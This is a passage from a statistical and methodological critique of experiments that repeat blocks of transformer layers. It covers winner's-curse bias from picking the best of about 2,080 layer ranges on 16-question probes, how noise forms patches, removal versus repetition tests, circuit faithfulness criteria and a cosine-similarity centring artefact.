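The gain is fairly strong evidence if it came from eight partial improvements, at least for a range chosen in advance, but weak evidence if it came from two repaired answers.

Even these standard errors are probably too small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The usual 95 per cent intervals contained the true score only 92.5 per cent of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. When a model answers every question correctly, the usual standard error is zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other intervals for right-or-wrong scores, but these do not directly apply to Ng's scoring, which gives partial credit. The problem extends beyond small tests. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting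 Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small.

### Picking the best of two thousand

All of this applies to a range chosen before the test. Ng scored 2,080 ranges and reported the best one, whose errors probably happened to raise its score. If all candidates are equally good, the winner's score is too high by σ*m*_N on average, where σ is the standard error and *m*_N is the expected largest of *N* independent draws from a standard normal distribution (*Decision System Engineering*, 2026).

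The next table applies this to layer ranges that have no effect. It uses the invented standard error of 0.075 for each probe, which gives a standard error of 0.106 for the sum of two probe scores with independent errors.

| Independent ranges with no effect | Expected best, in standard errors | Expected best gain on one probe | Expected best sum of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
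| 50 | 2.2 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 2,000 | 3.4 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Ng's best range gained 0.2104 on the two probes together, and the best range in Qwen3-4B gained 0.148. Both gains are smaller than the combined gain one would expect from the best of 50 useless ranges.

The gains could still be real, because a smaller spread would change the comparison. Ng's 0.2104 would exceed the expected best of 50 useless ranges if the changes on individual questions had a standard deviation below about 0.26, and the expected best of 2,000 if it were below about 0.17. Ng could calculate the actual standard deviation from the original answers in minutes.

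The table also exaggerates the problem in two ways. Many ranges ruin the model and have no chance of winning by luck, so the real number of competitors is smaller. Scores also have a ceiling, which the normal distribution ignores. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, picked winners among language-model configurations and small classifiers. With 16 questions in total, the winner's score was typically inflated by only about 60 per cent as much as the normal distribution predicts.

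Even so, the effect can be large. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a small test. With 16 questions, the final score on that test was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In a separate analysis of single choices based on 16 questions, only 1 to 51 per cent of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate was real. Each round compared four rewrites, far fewer than Ng's sweep, but the loops reused the same questions for up to 20 rounds and marked answers right or wrong. Because of these differences, the percentages don't apply to Ng's maps, but choosing by 16 questions is still risky there.

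### How noise forms patches

Neighbouring ranges overlap heavily, so the 2,080 results are far from independent. If cells in patches of about six by seven tend to rise and fall together, the map contains roughly 50 independent results, though nobody has measured the actual number. Having fewer independent results makes an extreme score less likely to occur by luck, which strengthens Ng's case for the gains.

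The same overlap weakens the case for circuits, because it makes errors look organised. If errors were independent, the cells that scored well by chance would be scattered across the map. When neighbouring cells share their errors, these cells usually cluster into a red patch with a peak and edges. We should therefore expect coherent patches from noise as well as from a real effect.

Even cells far apart on the map have related scores, because they are tested on the same questions. Suppose the unaltered 64-layer model gets one maths question completely wrong, and repeating layer 20 fixes it whatever other layers run twice. Every range that includes layer 20 then gains 1/16, or 0.0625. There are 21 × 44 = 924 such ranges, 44 per cent of the map, and they form a rectangle with sharp edges. The edges would reflect a real effect on that question, but with a different set of questions they might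 appear elsewhere or not at all.

Ng subtracts the unaltered model's score from every cell, so a chance error in that score affects the whole map. If a stray character made that model lose credit for one answer, every altered model that avoids the slip gains 0.0625. Hu and Tang include such a shared error in their model of selection. This error cannot change which range scores highest, but it can turn a neutral map red.

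Using the same questions for every range was still the right decision. Viakhirev and colleagues compared eight configurations of one language model using 64 questions. When all eight answered the same 64, the winner's score was 3.1 points too high on average. When each answered eight questions of its own, it was 18.9 points too high. Sharing questions removes much of the luck in which configuration wins. In the shared test, the chosen configuration was only 0.44 points worse than the true best, so a short test can find a good candidate even when it overstates its score.

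### Why a peak is harder to locate than a gain

Suppose repeating one range of layers truly raises the score by 0.10, and repeating a neighbouring range raises it by 0.09. Each measured gain has a standard error of 0.04, but the difference between them has a standard error of 0.03 because both ranges are tested on the same questions. The better range has less than a 1 per cent chance of appearing to lower the score, while the worse range has a 37 per cent chance of scoring higher than the better one. The test would show that repeating layers in this area helps, but it would be a poor guide to which layers to repeat.

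Brain researchers have the same difficulty when they average scans from several people and look for the point of strongest activity. Davenport, Nichols and Schwartzman (2022), in *Confidence regions for the location of peaks of a smooth random field*, worked out how far the observed peak is likely to be from the true one. Along a single line, and with enough scans, their result reduces to

$$SD(\text{location}) \approx \frac{SD(\text{slope of the noise in one scan})}{\sqrt{n}\;\times\;|\text{curvature of the true peak}|}$$

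The curvature is how sharply the true effect bends down around its peak. A flat peak is harder to locate than a sharp one, regardless of height. Davenport and colleagues also note that false peaks can appear wherever the true effect is flat, no matter how small the noise.

Each question in Ng's sweep corresponds to one person's scan, since it produces its own map of gains and losses. The formula doesn't apply directly, because layer numbers are whole numbers and one layer can change the result abruptly. Davenport and colleagues found that the formula needed more data than typical brain-scan studies have, and 16 questions is very few. But the main lesson still applies to the maths maps, because their broad red regions are flat enough that the best cell means little.

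In the Qwen3-4B results, the summed scores of the three best ranges differ by at most 0.023, about a third of one question, although one repeats 22 layers and another repeats just one. Among single layers, the gains from layers 5 and 24 fell short of layer 21's by less than half a question, though layer 5 is at the opposite end of the supposed reasoning zone. The blogger also concluded that emotional processing happens slightly earlier in the stack than mathematical processing. That conclusion compares two uncertain locations, each based on 16 questions, so it needs an error range for both.

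### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to publish the score change on every question for every range, which dnhkng's repository leaves out. A full sweep of Qwen3.5-27B produces 2,081 × 32 = 66,592 scores, which fit in a small file. Anyone could then see whether an edge on the map depends on one question or on ten.

The bootstrap uses those scores to estimate the uncertainty of the best range without running the model again. It draws 16 questions at random from the original 16, allowing repeats, and recalculates the whole map from them. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the location of the best range depends on the choice of questions. Every cell must use the same draw to preserve the connection between neighbouring cells. Each question is missing from about 36 per cent of the draws, so an edge that depends on one question will often move or vanish.

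The bootstrap can't add kinds of question that the original 16 lack, and Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals are too narrow on small tests. Using it to correct the winner's score is even riskier. *Valuing Winners* (2026) reports that some corrections of this kind overshoot when candidates are nearly tied, which is when a correction matters most.

Using some questions for the search and the rest for testing removes the winner's advantage, provided the test questions play no part in the choice. With only 16 questions, an even split leaves eight for the test and raises the illustrative standard error from 0.075 to 0.106. Testing on new questions is better. Hu and Tang found that 64 new questions removed the average bias from a reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about six points.

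In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) re-examined their own software, which searches for the best machine-learning model for a dataset. It had chosen the winning model using the same test data on which they reported its score. In a controlled rerun on 104 datasets, choosing on separate data lowered the software's share of wins against two rivals from 37.5 to 32.7 per cent. Reusing the test data inflated accuracy by only 0.27 points, about a fifth of what a simple formula predicted, because all the candidate models shared the same test data. Selection bias can therefore be mild, but half of their classification datasets had at least 6,000 test cases, far more than a probe of sixteen questions.

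A permutation test checks whether the best score on the whole map could be luck. If repeating layers made no difference apart from chance, a gain on any question would be as likely as an equal loss. The test picks some questions at random, reverses the sign of their changes in every cell, and records the new best score. Repeating this many times shows how high the best of 2,080 useless ranges tends to be, accounting for the overlap between them. Sixteen questions have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sign patterns, so a computer can check them all.

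Ruined ranges can distort the test, because reversing the sign of a heavy loss creates a large false gain. Dividing each cell's average by its standard error before choosing the best cell reduces this problem. The test also has little power if few answers change. If Ng's best maths gain came from two questions, a quarter of the sign patterns would leave it just as large, so it could never count as significant. A more direct alternative is to repeat the sweep with random changes to the hidden state instead of the second pass, similar to the noise control that Lys and colleagues used. Each of these maps takes as much compute as the original.

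Standard corrections for many comparisons also need no new runs, but only a very large gain would pass them. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. With 2,080 ranges, a gain must be about 4.1 standard errors above zero. If the standard error is the illustrative 0.075, that means a gain of 0.31, which is more than Qwen3.5-27B could achieve on either probe. The correction is too strict here because it treats overlapping ranges as separate tests. Sukthanker and Cameron avoided much of this difficulty by choosing their loops on held-out text and then comparing only a few of them on benchmarks. They used a bootstrap over the test questions and applied the Holm correction, a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni, to comparisons at several token limits.

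Researchers can also use a statistical model to analyse all the ranges together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired comparison to many models that answer the same questions. A joint analysis uses the data better than thousands of separate comparisons, but it cannot make up for too few questions.

### Re-testing the gains and the edges

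Ng's re-test on 120 maths questions and 139 emotion scenes partly answers the objection about gains. With the same invented spread of 0.3, the standard error of the sum falls from 0.106 to 0.037. The best gain on the larger sets was about 3.4 standard errors, slightly more than the 3.0 expected from the best of 397 independent ranges with no effect. Because the ranges overlap heavily, the real margin is probably wider. RYS-XLarge's higher leaderboard average is further support, since it comes from questions that were not used in the search. Setting aside the doubt about whether Ng's emotion gains all start from the same baseline, some real gain is therefore more likely than pure selection from noise.

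The re-test is less informative about the exact range, because Ng chose the final four by their scores on the larger sets. This was a second round of selection, so measuring those four without bias would require a third set of questions. The four sums differ by only 0.016, so their order could easily change.

The re-test gives little evidence about boundaries, because Ng selected the 397 configurations for their high scores, and confirming an edge also requires new scores for the poor ranges just outside it. No one has published a re-test of the edges that Ng drew on the GLM-4.7 map.

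Those edges would be easy to test, because a program can generate new arithmetic questions with little effort. Ng could rerun the 15 ranges from (35, 36) to (35, 50) on 1,000 new questions each. Including the unaltered model, this would take 16,000 answers, about half the number in the maths part of the Qwen3.5-27B sweep. With a spread of 0.3, the standard error of each gain would be below 0.01. If the gains still began when the range included layer 42 and vanished when it included layer 46, the edges would be real for this kind of arithmetic.

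## What a higher score says about a block's function

If Ng reran the GLM-4.7 ranges on a thousand new questions and found the same gains and edges, the results would show how an altered model behaves, but Ng's conclusion is about the unaltered model. In the second post, Ng writes that transformer reasoning is "organised into discrete functional circuits" and calls this a general property. Inferring these circuits from the gains takes several steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

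### From a gain to a circuit

| Claim | What it needs beyond the claim above it |
|---|---|
| A second pass raises the score | A gain on new questions that is too large for luck or selection |
| The block contributes to the ability | Evidence from the unaltered model, such as a loss of that ability when researchers remove the block |
| The block performs reasoning | An intermediate result that the hidden state lacks before the block and holds after it, and that steers the answer |
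| The block is a unit with edges | Layers that depend on one another more than on the layers outside, with the same edges under different tests |

Repeating a block can raise a probe's score even if the block normally contributes nothing to the ability being tested. For example, Ng's maths scoring function gives no marks for an answer written as 26,318, with the comma. If a block's second pass made the model less likely to write commas, the maths score would rise even if the block's ordinary pass played no part in arithmetic.

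A block can also be essential to an ability without doing any reasoning. Some layers have to turn a finished result into digits, and the model would fail every sum without them. Even a block that does reason may not be a single unit, because several processes of different lengths may run through the same layers. A range of layers would then help if it contained all of one process and did only slight harm to the others, and its edges would show where the gains outweigh the losses.

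Nearly all the evidence from the sweeps and the controlled studies concerns the first row of the table.

### Repeating and removing

Let *A*(*k*) be the model's score when it runs a block *k* times. Removing the block and repeating it measure different things:

$$\text{removal: } A(1) - A(0), \qquad \text{repetition: } A(2) - A(1)$$

Neither difference predicts the other. Soup needs salt, but a second helping of salt can spoil it.

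Layers in a blue region of Ng's map may still be important for the task, and early layers are the clearest example. Removing the first layer severely impairs a language model, while most other single layers are dispensable. Repeating early layers can be just as harmful, since damped loops that started in the first seven layers of Qwen3-8B destroyed its accuracy.

The same may be true of late layers. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) skipped one layer at a time in models that handle images and text, and measured how many more errors they made on GSM8K and MATH-500. Skipping late layers did the most harm, and the study concludes that most of the reasoning happens there. On Ng's maths map for Qwen2-72B, repeating late layers lowers the score. These results come from different models, so they don't contradict each other, but removal and repetition could easily lead to opposite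 conclusions about what late layers do. The removal result is also ambiguous, because skipping a late layer may disrupt how the model writes an answer it has already worked out.

Using both tests on the same block says more than either one alone:

| | Repeating helps | Repeating hurts |
|---|---|---|
| **Removing hurts** | The block does useful work, and more of it helps | The block does useful work, but only once |
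| **Removing changes little** | Other layers can cover for the block, or its second pass does something new | The block is dispensable, but the seam or the doubled update does damage |
| **Removing helps** | Any disturbance of the block helps, so it probably does harm | The block does harm, and a second pass does more |

Ng doesn't consider the possibility in the bottom left cell. Later training may have given a model a habit that interferes with reasoning, such as agreeing with its own mistakes, and a second pass through the block might help by disrupting that habit. Deleting the block would then help as well.

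A small drop in performance after removing a layer is hard to interpret because later layers can compensate for the missing one. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped, repeated and swapped layers in models that make predictions from tables, and read out a prediction after each layer. When a middle or late layer was skipped, predictions got worse at that point but recovered in later layers. When an early layer was skipped, they usually did not recover.

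*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) removes one layer's update at a time and tests the model on maths and factual recall. Applying this removal test to Ng's blocks would show whether the unaltered models rely on those blocks, and whether they rely on them more for maths than for factual recall.

### A block that only writes the answer

Suppose the early layers of a model have already found the right answer, and a later block only uses that result to raise the right token's raw score. Each pass through the block adds 0.8 to that score. A wrong token has a score of 1.0 from elsewhere in the model.

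| Passes through the block | Right answer | Rival | Probability of the right answer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 27% | Wrong |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 45% | Wrong |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 65% | Right |

The second pass corrects the answer without calculating anything. It strengthens the result the early layers already have, and would strengthen a wrong result equally. Suppose 20 questions out of 100 are close enough for this to change the answer, and the early layers have the right result for 14 of them and a wrong one for six. Running the block twice then corrects 14 answers and makes six correct answers wrong, which raises the score by eight points.

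Removing the block would not reveal the mistake. On easier questions, where the rival's score is only 0.5, the right answer outscores the rival after one pass through the block but not without it. A researcher who ran both tests would find that removing the block hurts arithmetic and repeating it helps, and might well call it a calculation circuit.

Loops may work partly by making small shifts in a model's hidden states. Lys and colleagues plotted the hidden states for one input with and without a damped loop and found that the two paths stayed close together. They suggest that such small shifts can change an answer by altering the margins between the raw scores of competing tokens.

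Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs*, measured what an extra pass adds. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model with 28 layers, and collected cases in which repeating a short block corrected a maths answer and cases in which it spoiled one. They then compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones:

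| Comparison | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Change from the extra pass and the same block's first update | 0.65 |
| Change from the extra pass and another block's update | 0.09 |
| Average change in corrected answers and average change in spoiled ones | 0.98 |

The extra pass mostly repeats what the block wrote the first time, although at 0.65 it could also add something new. The last row is harder to reconcile with the idea that the model checks its work on the second pass, because on average the block pushed the hidden state in almost the same direction whether it fixed the answer or made it worse.

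Averages can hide differences between questions. Given a helpful repeat and a harmful one on the same maths problem, a simple classifier ranked them correctly about 76 per cent of the time. Across problems this fell to 55 per cent, close to guessing, so the classifier was not detecting a general sign of successful reasoning.

Unlike a push towards one answer, a general rise in confidence leaves greedy answers unchanged, as flattening does. Štefánik and colleagues saw such a rise on maths problems with free-form answers. Repeats raised the probability of the correct text but did not improve the model's top answer. Using that probability to help choose a layer order for each problem lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 16.0 to 10.7 per cent.

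Ng also describes the model with a repeated block as "thinking longer", which suggests that a second pass resembles written reasoning. Štefánik and colleagues tested this by having models write several solutions to the same problem, then comparing pairs with the same opening at the first token where they differed. The layers' updates at that token resembled the changes from helpful and harmful repeats equally, and the resemblance was no stronger in correct solutions. This is evidence against treating a second pass and written reasoning as the same process, at least in the two models they tested.

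### Refinement, formatting and the seam

Many interpretability researchers think of the layers as gradually refining a guess. On this view, a second pass helps by adding another round of refinement. Ng's account also involves refinement, but adds that a particular block is specialised for reasoning and has to run as a whole. If refinement is general, repeats should also help with recall, the gains should fade gradually at the edges, and repeating some single layers should help. There is some evidence for each of these predictions. Damped loops improved results on knowledge questions, the maths gains on some maps form broad regions, and layer 33 alone gave most of Qwen3.5-27B's final gain.

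A general operation can replace several different layers if the model is trained to repeat it. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, a table model that ran one layer repeatedly performed about as well as a model with six separate layers, while a model that ran its single layer once did consistently worse.

Ordinary language models don't simply get better with each round, though. Štefánik and colleagues tried every block of up to four layers in the DeepSeek model and averaged the GSM8K accuracy over all positions:

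| Extra passes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% |
| 1 | 25.8% |
| 2 | 19.2% |
| 3 | 11.5% |
| 4 | 7.0% |

The hidden state didn't settle either. It moved less on the second pass than on the first, but then grew, reaching about five times its original size after eight passes. General refinement therefore doesn't by itself explain why only some positions help.

A score could rise because of better formatting, such as complete numbers without stray characters, without any change in reasoning. The measured effect of altering a model's layers can also depend heavily on how a test reads answers. MindSkip, which skips some attention steps to save computation, lowered a published average for Llama-3-8B only from 65.3 to 65.1 on tests that compared the probabilities of listed options. When Štefánik and colleagues made seven models write out the option they chose, MindSkip lowered their scores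 by 8 to 59 points. The models and questions differed from those in the published tests, but the much larger losses suggest that much of the damage was to the models' ability to write out an answer.

Tidier formatting can't explain the gain of Ng's RYS-XLarge on MuSR, because the Open LLM Leaderboard scored that benchmark by comparing the probabilities of the listed choices. But that gain was less than one standard error. Nobody has ruled out formatting as an explanation for the gains on the maths probe, which were the largest.

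Ng explains the blue walls at the two ends of the Qwen3.5-27B map by whether states are compatible at the seam. On this account, the middle layers can loop because their inputs and outputs have similar distributions, whereas a jump that crosses into the encoding or decoding layers feeds a layer the wrong kind of state. This plausible explanation undermines the use of edges to find functions. If layers 10 to 49 of a 64-layer model shared a format, each did a different job, and running any of them again helped slightly, ranges inside that stretch would be red and ranges that cross its ends would be blue. The map would show a large region with sharp edges, although no two of the layers work together.

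Štefánik and colleagues found some evidence that compatibility matters. For each of 419 maths problems, they compared a layer order that gave the right answer with one that gave a wrong answer. Both orders repeated a block and used the same number of passes. In 69 per cent of the pairs, the wrong run's final hidden state pointed further away from the states that ordinary runs produce. The size of the state made no clear difference, as expected if rescaling cancels it. The link is moderate, and the unusual state could be a result of the error rather than its cause.

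If the seam is the main obstacle, a little training should make more locations usable. Sukthanker and Cameron briefly trained Qwen3-8B with loops in different places. After training, the location that had been best without it no longer clearly beat shifted loops or a random arrangement on three benchmarks. This is only weak support, because the model trained with the loop scored within a point of the same model trained without one, which left little difference between locations to find.

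Compatibility explains which blocks can be repeated without harm, but it cannot explain why repeating a block improves the score, so one of the other explanations must also apply.

### Maths, emotions and the logic of dissociation

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they infer what brain regions do from injuries. If damage to one region impairs a patient's arithmetic but not their recognition of emotions, they call it a single dissociation. Ng's "math organ" in GLM-4.7 fits this pattern because it has no counterpart on the emotion map, but the evidence is a higher math score instead of an impairment.

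A single dissociation is weak evidence because the tasks may differ in difficulty or sensitivity. Suppose both scores depend on the same general quality *x*, through the curve

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Suppose the model starts at *x* = 0 on the hard maths questions and at *x* = 3 on the easier emotion questions. A repeat that raises *x* by 0.5 on both lifts the maths score from 0.50 to 0.62 but the emotion score only from 0.95 to 0.97. The maths map would turn red and the emotion map would stay almost white, even though *x* rose by the same amount on both tasks.

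A double dissociation, in which one injury harms arithmetic but spares emotion recognition and another does the reverse, is stronger evidence. Differences in difficulty can't produce this pattern if both scores always rise with the same underlying quality. Ng's single-layer results for Qwen3.5-27B hint at a double dissociation, because repeating layer 10 raised the maths score more than repeating layer 27 did, while repeating layer 27 raised the emotion score slightly more. But the emotion deltas differ by only 0.006, which is about a tenth of one scene's score on a 16-scene probe and too small to count as evidence.

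Even a large double dissociation could have a single cause if one of the scores rises to a peak and then falls. More extreme emotion ratings raise the emotion score until they match the reference ratings, then lower it. Suppose two repeats differ only in how strongly they push the model's outputs. The weaker one might improve the emotion score and leave the maths score unchanged, while the stronger one might correct several sums but overshoot the reference ratings.

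A double dissociation does not prove that a system has a separate part for each task. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), David Plaut damaged a neural network trained to map written words to their meanings. Damage in one place hurt performance on abstract words more than on concrete words, and severe damage in another place did the reverse, although the network had no separate parts for abstract and concrete words.

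Jonas and Kording illustrated the problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand completely, and ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on it. They then disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the rest stopped only one game, so a researcher could have concluded that certain transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording point out that this would be badly misleading, because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding, that the games use in different ways.

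Ng's "math organ" may be a similar case. A block that helps with cube roots but not with emotions could perform an operation that happens to matter more for long numbers, such as keeping track of position in a sequence. Finding out would require testing many tasks that share some operations and differ in others.

Štefánik and colleagues come closer to such a test, with 113 varied tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests. For each task, they chose one of 96 layer orders using ten worked examples, then tested the DeepSeek model on other questions:

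| Layer order | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary order | 42.5% |
| Best single order for all tasks | 45.6% |
| Order chosen with another task's examples | 42.5% |
| Order chosen with the task's own examples | 51.8% |

The best layer order depends on the task, which is better evidence of specialisation than a comparison of two probes. But 81 of the tasks were multiple-choice and 32 required written answers, so some of the benefit may come from matching the order to the answer format. Some of the orders also skipped layers.

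### What interpretability asks of a circuit

Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, set out criteria that later work on circuits often uses. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They identified 26 attention heads that are mainly responsible for the completion and described what each group of heads does.

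*M* is the whole model, *C* is the circuit, and *F* is performance on the task, measured here as the raw score of the right name minus that of the wrong one. *K* is any set of parts from the circuit, and *M* ∖ *K* is the model without those parts.

| Criterion | Requirement | How Ng's blocks stand |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | *F*(*C*) is close to *F*(*M*), so the circuit alone behaves like the model | Nobody has tested a block with the rest of the model neutralised |
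| Completeness | *F*(*C* ∖ *K*) is close to *F*(*M* ∖ *K*) for every *K*, so the circuit leaves out no important parts | Nobody has tested this |
| Minimality | Each part makes a large difference in at least one test, so the circuit includes no idle parts | Doubtful in Qwen3.5-27B, where layer 33 gives most of the gain |

Kevin Wang and colleagues tested their circuit in GPT-2 small by replacing the output of every attention head outside it with an average that carries no information about the particular sentence. The circuit reached a score difference of 3.10, which is 87 per cent of the whole model's 3.56. Keeping only layers 45 to 51 of Qwen2-72B and replacing the rest in the same way would probably break the model, because those layers need input that earlier layers have prepared. A fair test would have to keep the supporting parts as well, and the resulting circuit would be much larger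 than a block of seven layers.

A positive delta measures task performance, not faithfulness to the whole model's behaviour. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods by Mueller and colleagues (2025), scores circuits on each separately. One score, like Ng's deltas, rewards good performance on the task. The other penalises any departure from the whole model's behaviour, including better performance, because a circuit that outperforms the model can't fully explain what the model does.

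*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Joseph Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that a circuit's measured faithfulness depends heavily on how researchers neutralise the parts outside it, for example whether they use averages or values from another input. Failing one version of the test would therefore not refute Ng's reading. Unlike the maps, though, these tests do examine the components themselves.

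### The best case for Ng's reading

Ng's best evidence that a block works as a unit is that, on the GLM-4.7 map, ranges starting at layer 35 don't help until they span eight layers. If the gains came from a stronger push or general refinement, shorter ranges should help at least a little. If they came from compatibility, shorter ranges should usually do better, since a shorter jump tends to change the hidden state less. A natural explanation is that the layers form a sequence that has to run nearly to its end before it helps, as long as the pattern holds on new questions.

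*Accordion* (2026) contains separate evidence that neighbouring layers depend on one another during a second pass. In a model that runs layers 7 to 18 twice, the experiment removed the second-pass updates of three layers, first one at a time and then together, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. If the layers contributed independently, removing all three would worsen prediction by the sum of the three single effects. The joint effect was 96 to 103 per cent of that sum for layers spaced four apart, but only 15 to 33 per cent for adjacent layers.

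In a strict recipe, three steps contribute *V* together and nothing unless all of them run. Removing any one step loses *V*, so the three single losses add up to 3*V*. Removing all three together also loses *V*, which is exactly a third of that sum. The measured figure was 15 per cent, so removing one layer did more than twice as much damage on average as removing all three. On average, then, running two of the three layers was worse than running none of them.

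However, the experiment doesn't show boundaries between separate units. All four groups of neighbouring layers, which were made by dividing the twelve layers into threes, gave this result. If the model had separate units, some groups should have straddled a boundary and behaved differently. The spaced layers also acted almost independently, which rules out a single twelve-step process. The results are consistent with each layer relying on its neighbours, and a gap between layers could do harm through mismatched hidden states alone.

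A transformer can contain blocks with real boundaries. Kapl and colleagues examined the internals of a model grown by copying middle layers in groups of four. The relative size of the attention updates rose and fell every four layers, and one layer in each group drew on an unusually wide range of earlier layers. They found this pattern without scoring any answers. But the training method had built the groups in, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces them.

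The strongest evidence that repeating layers can help with reasoning comes from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples and applying it to a new grid. Štefánik and colleagues converted the puzzles to text with four possible answers. With its layers in their usual order, the DeepSeek model solved 27.1 per cent of 177 new puzzles. Repeating layers 15 to 18, which were chosen using other puzzles, raised this to 44.6 per cent, or about 31 more puzzles. The gain is far larger than chance would explain and is unrelated to arithmetic formatting.

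A puzzle counted as solved only if the model picked the right grid under three different orderings of the options, so some of the gain may come from more consistent choices rather than a better grasp of the rule. The improvement was also specific to a weak model. Qwen3-8B solved 73.3 per cent of the puzzles with its layers in their usual order and 69.9 per cent with layer orders chosen for each puzzle.

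### Experiments that would separate the explanations

| Experiment | Ng's reading predicts | Another result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Add the block's first update again without rerunning its layers | The gain disappears | A stronger push, if the gain remains |
| Leave out one layer of the second pass at a time | The gain disappears whichever layer is missing | Refinement, if each layer costs a little, or one helpful layer, if only one matters |
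| Allow only digits in answers and fix their number | The gain remains | Formatting, if the gain disappears |
| Train a small adapter at the seam for ranges on both sides of an edge | The edge stays in place | Incompatible formats, if the edge moves or vanishes |
| Remove the block and test maths, emotions and factual recall | Reasoning suffers most | A general role, if everything suffers equally, or a harmful block, if scores rise |
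| Replace the second pass with random changes of the same size | Random changes don't help | An unspecific disturbance, if they help as much |

Adding the first update again is probably the most useful of these experiments and one of the least compute-intensive. If *h*ᵢ enters the block and *h*ⱼ leaves it, the experiment passes *h*ⱼ + (*h*ⱼ − *h*ᵢ) to the next layer without running the block on its own output. In the toy case, this produces the same raw score of 1.6 as a real second pass.

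*Refit the Probe* (2026) offers a useful standard for the random control. It removes a direction that seems to carry some information from the hidden state, and compares the damage with the damage from removing random directions in the same layer. It counts the effect as specific to a layer only if it is at least three times as large as the effect of removing random directions. Ng could set a similar threshold for gains.

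None of these experiments would show that a block reasons. To show that, researchers would have to find an intermediate result and change it. Suppose a model is computing 17 × 3 + 20, which is 71, and they replace the block's update with the one it makes for 19 × 3 + 40, which is 97. If the block supplies the product, the model should combine 57 with the original 20 and output 77. If the block only writes the final answer, the model should output 97, and if the block has no part in the calculation, the model should still output 71.

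## Checking the middle layers by other methods

Nearly all the evidence for Ng's circuits comes from repeating layers and scoring the answers, so a flaw in that procedure would affect most of it. Other researchers have compared hidden states, removed layers or switched off small sets of weights. Most of their evidence supports only the claim that transformers have a broad middle zone, whose layers share a format that depends little on the language of the input. Ng's reading of the maps needs the more specific claim that a short block inside this zone does a particular job, such as arithmetic.

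### The same sentence in different languages

After reading Ng's first post, Evan Maunder gave a model the same sentence in English, Mandarin and Base64 and compared the hidden states at every layer using cosine similarity. According to Ng, the hidden states for the three versions became similar within a few layers, stayed almost identical through the middle layers and separated again near the end.

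High similarity means little on its own, because all the hidden states at a given layer tend to point in roughly the same direction. Three unrelated sentences might also look alike. Ng therefore ran a version with different meanings on Qwen3.5-27B, using a sentence about photosynthesis, a line of verse about the moon and the tide, and a Chinese translation of each. Ng pooled each sentence's hidden states into one vector per layer and compared all six pairs:

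| Pairs | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Same content, different language | 0.920 |
| Different content, same language | 0.882 |
| Different content, different language | 0.835 |

Pairs of sentences that shared content scored 0.085 higher in similarity than pairs with nothing in common, and pairs that shared a language scored 0.047 higher. Ng's hypothesis predicts that content would have the larger effect. But even the pairs with nothing in common scored 0.835, so most of the similarity comes from a component that all four sentences share.

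Ng removed that component by centring, which subtracts the average of the four vectors from each of them at every layer:

$$u_i = x_i - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} x_j$$

After centring, the sentences grouped by language in layers 0 to 5 and by content from about layer 10 to layer 50. From about layer 55, the translations became less similar again. In the middle layers, sentences in the same language with different content had negative similarities. Ng interprets this as the model "actively separating" content from language.

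Centring makes negative values unavoidable, however. The four centred vectors always add up to zero. If they all have length *r*, and θᵢⱼ is the angle between vectors *i* and *j*, then

$$0 = \Bigl\|\sum_{i} u_i\Bigr\|^2 = 4r^2 + 2r^2\sum_{i<j}\cos\theta_{ij} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_{i<j}\cos\theta_{ij} = -2$$

The six similarities must therefore average −1/3 for any four sentences. If the two translation pairs reach 0.8, the other four pairs must average −0.9, whether or not the model separates anything.

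Equal lengths also mean that, since *u*₁ + *u*₂ = −(*u*₃ + *u*₄), the angle between the first two vectors must equal the angle between the last two. The two translation pairs therefore have the same similarity, as do the two same-language pairs and the two remaining pairs. Ng's six curves contain only three different values, which add up to −1. These results hold only approximately because real hidden states differ somewhat in length, but the agreement between the fact and the poem is still not independent confirmation.

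The centred plot shows whether content or language groups the sentences more strongly at each layer, and the change from language to content and back is informative. But it comes from only four sentences, and the two originals differ in genre as well as topic, so the middle layers might be separating textbook prose from verse rather than one topic from another.

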